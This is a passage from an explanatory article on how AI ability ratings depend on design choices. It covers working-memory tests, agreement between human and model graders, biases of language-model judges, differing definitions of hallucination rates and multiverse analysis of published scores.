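On lists of 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. Some of the low scores come from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 main items right under the strict rule, but all 60 with written steps. On the longer lists, all its answers ran past the length limit. But GPT-5.2 followed the rules and still got only 21 of the 140 longer items right, compared with 56 of the 60 main ones.

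Another control separates updating values from looking them up. Llama 3.3 70B gave the right final values in 53 of 60 cases when the updates affected only other people, so it only had to find the starting numbers. When the updates affected the people it was asked about, it was right in 4 of 60. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and current ones may handle longer lists, but the task is useful because of the contrast between the two conditions.

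### Whether the human label still fits

If only outcomes matter, a model with the list in view doesn't need to hold it in mind. A lawyer who asks a model for a clause on page 40 wants it to look the clause up. Burnell and colleagues generally take this position and disregard mechanism, but their definition of working memory is less neutral about it. They place working memory among the executive functions and define it as the ability to manipulate information "internally in service of a goal", for example to do intermediate calculations. A model that writes its running totals in a visible answer arguably isn't working internally, but one that writes them in private reasoning probably is, because Burnell and colleagues count thoughts in the form of language as internal. Whether a system passes could therefore depend on where it writes the same text.

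Huang and colleagues argue that n-back tests often fail to separate holding information from retrieving it from the input, so only a task with a hidden state tests working memory. That rule is too strict. People also fail n-back partly because of interference, and Gong's results suggest that something similar limits models even though the whole sequence stays in their input. Asking a system to pick a number without stating it is a good test of whether it can commit to an unstated choice, but that ability is narrower than working memory.

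The strongest case against the human label is that it encourages wrong predictions. Someone who hears that a person can repeat 50 digits will reasonably expect that person to keep a running score over five changes. Llama 3.1 70B was among the models that repeated 50 digits, yet its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, got only about half of the *WMIP* items with three to seven updates right. Ratings labelled "recall from visible text" or "updating without written steps" would not lead readers to infer one ability from the other. The human label is more defensible for a score that combines several such tasks, provided the evaluator shows that scores on those tasks correlate across systems.

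An evaluator could also measure span with a task that is still hard for machines, such as keeping a running total, rather than with list repetition. The rating would be the largest number of updates after which the system still gives the right total four times out of five, with and without written steps. People could take the same test with and without paper.

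## Whether different graders reach the same rating

Two graders with the same answer key will agree on whether a running total is right. Many of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues list have no answer key, so a grader has to decide whether a paragraph is well organised, whether a voice sounds robotic, or whether an unusual use for a pencil is original enough to count.

### Which tasks need judgment

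| Task | Points | What the grader has to decide | What guidance the grader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a sentence, a paragraph and an essay | 3 | Is it clear and well organised? | 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, is enough |
| Listing ideas, rephrasings and solutions to a problem | 3 | Which answers count as different, and how original are they? | A time limit, typically 60 seconds, and the standard of a typical well-educated adult |
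| Captions for images and short videos | Up to 4, shared with three other tasks | Does the caption describe the main content? | Sample pictures and clips with model answers |
| Generated images and videos | 3 | Does the result show what the prompt asked for? | Sample prompts |
| Natural speech and conversation | 3 | Does it sound human and flow well? | Two sentences to say aloud, and a conversation on any topic |
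| Recalling a story and a film | 2 | Does the answer capture the plot, motives and themes? | A 48-hour delay and, for the story, a list of what to look for |

Restyling speech and editing images also need a grader's opinion, so judgment affects up to 20 of the 100 points. Only the writing tasks come with a scoring guide and a required score. For the rest, the grader decides how many items to use and what quality is good enough. A grader could test natural speech with the two sample sentences or with two hundred. The scheme is more exact elsewhere. For example, a system that has to recall a set of 10 to 20 words should name at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names should be correct.

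### What readers can check

Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable, which would require seeing what the grader saw. The paper gives the points for each ability but not the answers that earned them, and it reports no figure for agreement between graders on any of the 47 abilities. It matters less that the matrix puzzles are private, because two graders who had them should agree.

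The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave GPT-5 a total of 58%. Its summary table listed five points for working memory, but its detailed table listed four. Later versions list four in both tables and give a total of 57%.

This looks like a copying or addition error, which any reader could have found by comparing the two tables. A grader's misjudgment would be much harder to find. GPT-5 earned two of the three points for voice. Natural speech is worth two and conversation one, so it must have passed on speech and failed on conversation. If another listener had found the voice robotic, the total would have dropped by two points, twice as much as the correction, and readers could not have detected the disagreement from either table.

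### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Suppose two graders each look at the same twenty generated images and pass or fail them:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First grader fails | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 15 of the 20 images, or 75%. But both graders pass most images, so they would often agree even if they never looked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

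κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first grader passes 75% of the images and the second passes 70%. By chance, both would pass an image 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time, and both would fail it 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. Observed agreement is 75%, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair" agreement.

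Kappa can also mislead when graders pass nearly every image. If two graders each fail a different one of 20 images, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts as well.

For grades on a scale, such as essay marks from 0 to 6, researchers usually measure agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Correlation is a poor substitute because a grader who always marks one point lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with them. If the pass mark is 4, that grader fails every essay the colleague gave a 4.

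The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things graded. Suppose the variance between essays is 1.0, the variance from differences in graders' strictness is 0.2, and the remaining noise is 0.8. The intraclass correlation for one grader is then 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. Averaging two graders' scores halves the strictness and noise variances, which raises the figure to 0.67, and averaging three raises it to 0.75. Readers therefore need to know whether a published figure describes one grader or the average of a panel.

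### How closely people agree

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reviews older British studies of essay marking. These found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory psychology courses, and of 0.47 to 0.72 when two people marked university exam answers blind. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the median, markers who correlate at 0.47 agree on whether an essay passes about 66% of the time, and markers who correlate at 0.93 agree about 88% of the time.

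Originality can be harder to rate consistently. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), two people who had judged hackathons before rated the novelty of 30 projects. Their kappa was only 0.18 in one comparison, and agreement fell as the rating scale got finer. Graders of the pencil question may agree more, since short answers to a single question are probably easier to compare than whole projects.

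The scheme also requires comparing the system's ideas with those of a typical adult. Researchers have often made this comparison, but their findings conflict. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that people beat language models at such tasks in some experiments and lost to them in others, probably because the methods differed. A grader could find published support for giving the points or for withholding them.

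### An essay scorer that passed every model

A study cited for the writing pass mark shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, collected 200 essays from each of ten language models. The essays were scored from 0 to 6 by professional GRE raters, who didn't know that an AI had written any of them, and by e-rater, the scoring software that the GRE uses alongside people.

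| Model | Average from human raters | Average from e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

If a model needs an average score of 4 to pass, six of the ten pass with human raters and all ten pass with e-rater. The gap is widest for the 2023 Llama model. Human raters gave 1.5% of its essays a 4 or better, and e-rater gave 78.5% a 4 or better. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's makers calibrated it on human writing, where good grammar tends to go with good thinking. AI essays have almost faultless grammar but can be shallow, and e-rater doesn't detect the shallowness.

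GPT-4's writing points don't depend on this choice, because the human raters gave all its essays at least a 4. The choice matters for weaker systems, and so does the wording of the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues require "a 4 or greater" without saying whether this applies to the average score or to the typical essay's score. Mistral's average from the human raters is just under 4, but 79% of its essays scored 4 or more.

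### Language models as judges

Human graders are expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models to grade. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that compared the two. Weighted kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most were above 0.30. Because agreement varies so much, good agreement in one study is little reason to trust a model as a judge elsewhere.

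Corsi and colleagues found the same problem with models from 2026. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best weighted kappa from any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models gave marks too close to the middle. On average, the combined models marked work about 12 points too high if people had given it below 50, and first-class work about 12 points too low.

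The three models agreed with each other very well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 for their average mark. But all three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks matched the human marks worst. An evaluator who used three models as independent graders could therefore report excellent agreement on an inaccurate rating.

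Researchers also use models to judge creative answers. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, had one language model judge another's answers to the Alternative Uses Task, which resembles the pencil question and asks for uses of an everyday object such as a tin can. But models' creativity ratings match people's only loosely. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.50 between the average of six models and the average of three trained people. Models trained on people's ratings do better, and *S-DAT* (2025) cites correlations of up to 0.81 for such models on the Alternative Uses Task. However, a scorer trained on human answers may not work on answers from machines, as e-rater's results show.

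Model judges also have biases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. On one benchmark, a judge that matched people's choices about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Some of the gap is probably because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie.

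Their finding about repeatability is more worrying. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, almost always gave the same verdicts when shown the same pairs again (reliability above 0.95), yet it favoured one position regardless of content, by 19 percentage points more than an even split. Among the larger models, this bias was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 8 points for GPT-5.4.

Formatting can matter even more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A system that breaks its paragraph on exercise into bullet points might therefore do better with a model judge than with a person.

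Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, but Soumik found a clear one in three of the five models. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in more than length, whereas Soumik padded an answer without adding content. Soumik's method seems the better test of whether padding helps an answer.

Captions and generated images need judges that can process pictures. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that such judges still favour answers based on their position and length, and tend to score their own output higher. An evaluator should at least avoid grading a model with itself or a closely related model.

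### What raises agreement, and what it costs

A rubric that describes each score is the usual first step, but the evidence that rubrics help model judges is mixed. Soumik combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran every comparison twice, with the answers in swapped order, which doubled the number of model calls. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. Corsi and colleagues found that the universities' full rubrics helped none of their three models and made Gemini 3 Flash noticeably worse. Human markers use these rubrics too, and experienced markers in the same department also interpret such criteria differently.

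Anchor examples, or sample answers with agreed scores, make a rubric more concrete. In earlier work that Corsi and colleagues cite, GPT-4 came close to human agreement on short essays by second-language writers only when it had such examples. The human raters who used Zhou and colleagues' demand scales also had examples for every level, and they agreed well. Someone has to collect and score the examples and keep them out of training data.

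The most direct check is blind double grading, in which two people grade the same work without knowing which system produced it or what the other decided. The six rows of the first table contain 15 separate tasks. With 20 items per task and five minutes per item, two graders would need a total of 50 hours per system. That is far less than the 10,000 hours a full human comparison might take, with a thousand participants spending ten hours each.

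Twenty items per task are still few. In the worked example, the standard error of kappa is about 0.24, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. Pooling all 300 decisions would narrow the margin of error to about ±0.12, but the pooled figure could hide the fact that graders agree on captions and disagree on originality.

A panel of models with one person checking a sample costs less. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used three model judges to rate analogies and blended concepts. The intraclass correlation for their average rating was 0.48 to 0.67, which implies only about 0.24 to 0.40 for a single judge. One of the researchers then rated 60 items blind with the same rubric and agreed with the panel's majority 66% of the time, or 75% when the panel was unanimous. The evaluator could therefore send split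 decisions to a person first, though the researcher also disagreed with a quarter of the unanimous ones.

Evaluators could replace some judgments with counts. For the pencil question, they could collect lists from a few hundred people and credit an idea as original if fewer than one person in twenty listed it. For story recall, they could write down ten plot points and motives beforehand and count how many the answer includes. Graders would agree much more often, but a system that listed all ten points and misunderstood the story's theme would get full marks.

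## How much ratings change under other reasonable designs

Ratings depend on more than the graders. Another evaluator could have chosen different tasks, weights, conditions or pass marks and defended them just as well. An evaluator can test how much these choices matter by redoing the rating under the alternatives. When the published results allow this, large differences between systems usually remain, but the exact level of a rating and the order of two similar systems often change.

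### Multiverse analysis

Researchers can do this kind of check with multiverse analysis, which *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes as testing a set of defensible combinations of analytic choices to see whether an effect is robust. Suppose a researcher studying whether smaller classes raise grades must choose one of three exams, decide whether to drop pupils who changed schools, and decide whether to adjust for family income. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. If smaller classes raise grades in 11 of them, the result is fairly safe, but if they do so in only six, the published answer depended on the researcher's choices.

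The main danger is p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one they like. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. AI agents reproduced the main estimate of each of 324 finance papers, then counted how many alternative analyses gave an estimate in the same direction. One agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent ran one, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies a similar procedure to ten papers and compares the choices that decided each result with what the original paper said about them.

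These studies reanalyse other people's data. The nearest equivalent for AI evaluation is *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), which audits the graders in benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a per-ability rating.

### The published ratings under other weights

Hendrycks and colleagues published enough detail in their tables for a small multiverse analysis, which recalculates the ratings under other reasonable designs. The recalculated ratings below are our own, rescaled to ten points.

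The working memory test has ten tasks worth one point each. Two use text, two use sound, four use images or video, and two combine senses. GPT-4 earned only the two text points. GPT-5 earned those, one point for images or video, and one for combining senses.

| Design for working memory | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published: ten tasks weighted equally | 2 | 4 |
| Four modalities weighted equally | 2.5 | 4.4 |
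| Sound left out | 2.5 | 5 |
| Text and images only | 3.3 | 5 |
| Text only | 10 | 10 |

An evaluator who always includes text can include or leave out each of the other three modalities, and can weight either tasks or modalities equally, which gives 12 different designs. GPT-5 rates higher than GPT-4 in ten of them and ties with it in the other two, which are text alone and text with sound. But GPT-5's rating ranges from 3.8 to 10, so the conclusion that it has a weak working memory depends on the design.

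Even the tie on text depends on which tasks an evaluator counts as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5's better handling of long material also raised its score for reading documents, which they count under reading and writing. If they had counted document reading under working memory, GPT-5 would have been ahead on text too.

The rating for on-the-spot reasoning also changes. GPT-5 scores 7 out of 10 in that domain. If the evaluator leaves out theory of mind and planning, which have no label in CHC theory, GPT-5 gets four of the remaining seven points, or 5.7 out of 10. If the evaluator keeps those two and drops the drawn matrix puzzles instead, GPT-5's rating is probably 8.8, since both of its induction points seem to have come from puzzles described in words. GPT-4 scores zero under all of these designs.

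Both models score 4 out of 10 on long-term memory retrieval. CHC theory counts only the fluency part, on which both would score 6.7.

The published points don't always determine what a rating would be if each task counted equally. GPT-5, for example, could have earned its two points for perception with anywhere from one to four of the five tasks. Its equal-weight credit for perception could therefore be 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 or 3.2, and its rating for visual processing, published as 4, could range from 2.8 to 5.2.

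Changing the task weights cannot alter a rating of zero or ten. GPT-5 failed all nine long-term storage tasks and got every point for mathematics, so it would keep both ratings under any weights. Different test conditions, such as letting the system use saved notes, could still change these ratings.

### What counts as a made-up answer

Some designs differ only in how they define a term. To earn the four points for avoiding made-up facts, a system needs a "hallucination rate" under 5% on SimpleQA, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't define that rate. An evaluator could divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions asked, the number attempted, or the number not answered correctly. The table applies all three definitions to invented systems that are each asked 100 questions.

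| Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 4 | 6% | 6.3% | 60% |
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 2% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | Undefined | 0% |

The second system passes under two definitions and fails badly under the third, although it gives the most right answers. The last system passes under two definitions without giving any right answers. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise notes that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. A limit on wrong answers therefore needs to be paired with a minimum share of right answers.

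The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the third definition, which measures how often a system guesses when it doesn't know. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Two Google models did much better, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

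To convert these into shares of all questions, an evaluator also needs the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a net score *N* and a rate *h*, both as fractions, the share of right answers is

*R* = (*N* + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a net score of 54 for Carbon. With *h* = 0.11, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly. If the 5% limit applied to this test, Carbon would pass if the evaluator divided its wrong answers by all questions, but fail if the evaluator divided them by the questions it attempted (about 7%) or by those it didn't answer correctly (11%).

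Two other models get the same verdict whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only over those not answered correctly. Argon passes either way, because its rate is 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and its share of all questions can't be higher. Astra fails either way, because its rate is 59%, and it would have to answer more than 91% of all questions correctly to bring its share of all questions below 5%. The best model on that list answered 68% correctly. GPT-5's zero in 2025 would also stand, because its rate was already far above the limit and the other two definitions would only raise it.

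Scoring rules may also affect how models behave. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Its own net score subtracts wrong answers, so guessing can lower a model's score, and a model that declines every question gets zero.

Most models' net scores fell when the firm removed questions that had become too easy. But scores on its public and private questions were nearly the same across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

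### Repeated tries and reworded questions

An evaluator also has to decide how often to ask a question and whether to vary its wording. Kelly's team at Google DeepMind built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure what these choices hide on tasks that most people find easy. In one task, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

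The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so the models' scores differ much less when one success is enough than when every try must succeed.

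These figures depend on how the team chose questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if that failure looked absurd for such a capable model. The results therefore don't estimate models' reliability on easy questions in general, which would probably be higher. Not all the questions are hard for models, either. A question that each of the five models gets wrong only one time in 20 would still have had a 64% chance of producing at least one error in their 20 combined tries.

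Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. This is good evidence that visual perception remains a weak point. But the 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve images, so it isn't an error rate. Some categories are too small to rate. Causal reasoning, for example, has only two families, so one failure would cut a model's consistency score from 100% to 50%.

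Repetition can also change the order of the models. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports how many times out of three each model was right on 226 questions about changes in land seen from satellites. Three possible scores follow from those counts:

| Model | Right all three times | Average for one try | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81% | 84% | 86% |
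| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81% | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19% | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 40% | 63% |

If a model has to be right every time, Opus beats Sonnet, and Luna and Qwen are tied. If one success is enough, Sonnet beats Opus, and Luna is 20 points ahead of Qwen. Neither Luna nor Qwen comes near the other three models under any of the rules.

Most of Opus's errors came from 20 questions that it got wrong on all three tries. It was right 89% of the time and got all three tries right on 85% of the questions. If its errors were random, that second figure would be about 70%. Averaging more runs would make its score steadier but wouldn't show whether those 20 questions test the ability or something else.

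### The same ability on another test

The choice of test can change a rating more than the choice of rule. GPT-6 Astra scored below people on one recent test of visual tasks and above them on another. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning. Astra scored highest of the models, at 53.6%, but people scored 93.1%.

*FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial intelligence. On questions about relations, such as which objects are closest to another, Astra scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%. On questions about how many objects are within a given distance, Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

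Both results could be right, because judging distances is a different skill from reading a picture intuitively. An evaluator can report two narrow ratings with some confidence. But whether Astra rates above or below human level in visual processing as a whole depends almost entirely on the proportion of each kind of question in the test.

### Running a multiverse on one ability

For induction, an evaluator could present the puzzles as drawings or as text, offer answer options or ask for a free answer, and run the system at three levels of reasoning effort, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 test conditions. The evaluator can then score the results from each condition under two credit rules and rate each score against two reference groups, which gives 48 ratings. Changing the credit rule or the reference group requires no further runs of the system, but each reference group needs to have taken the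 same puzzles.

Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that Reynolds discusses, can help an evaluator decide which choices to vary. The evaluator varies several conditions, such as the items or the occasion, and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in scores. In an invented example, changing the wording of a prompt contributes a variance of 9 and repeating the same prompt contributes 1. Five runs with one wording leave an error variance of 9 + 1/5 = 9.2, or about 3 points either way. Five wordings with one run each leave (9 + 1)/5 = 2, or about 1.4 points. Both plans use five runs, but the second gives a much more precise rating.

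Prompt wording can also affect results when AI systems do the analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis reached different but defensible conclusions, and that explicit encouragement in the prompt could shift those conclusions substantially. It recommends publishing the exact prompts, which would be sensible for ability ratings too.

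*Agentic Path Maps* warns that including too many alternatives in a multiverse, or badly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that no single multiverse is correct. GPT-5's lead in ten of 12 designs therefore doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that it has the better working memory. Adding a dozen designs that use only text or sound would change the count to ten of 24 without any new evidence. The multiverse is useful because it shows which choice changes the answer. Here, that choice is whether the test includes images or tasks that combine the senses.

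Some alternative designs also change the claim that a rating supports. A text-only design gives GPT-5 full marks, but it supports a claim only about memory for text. Combining its results with those from designs that use sound and images makes working memory ratings look more uncertain than they are. The evaluator should first state the claim and then vary only the design choices that don't change it.

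Reynolds warns that even a stable average can hide differences that matter for a later use, so an evaluator who publishes the spread should also publish the results for each task.
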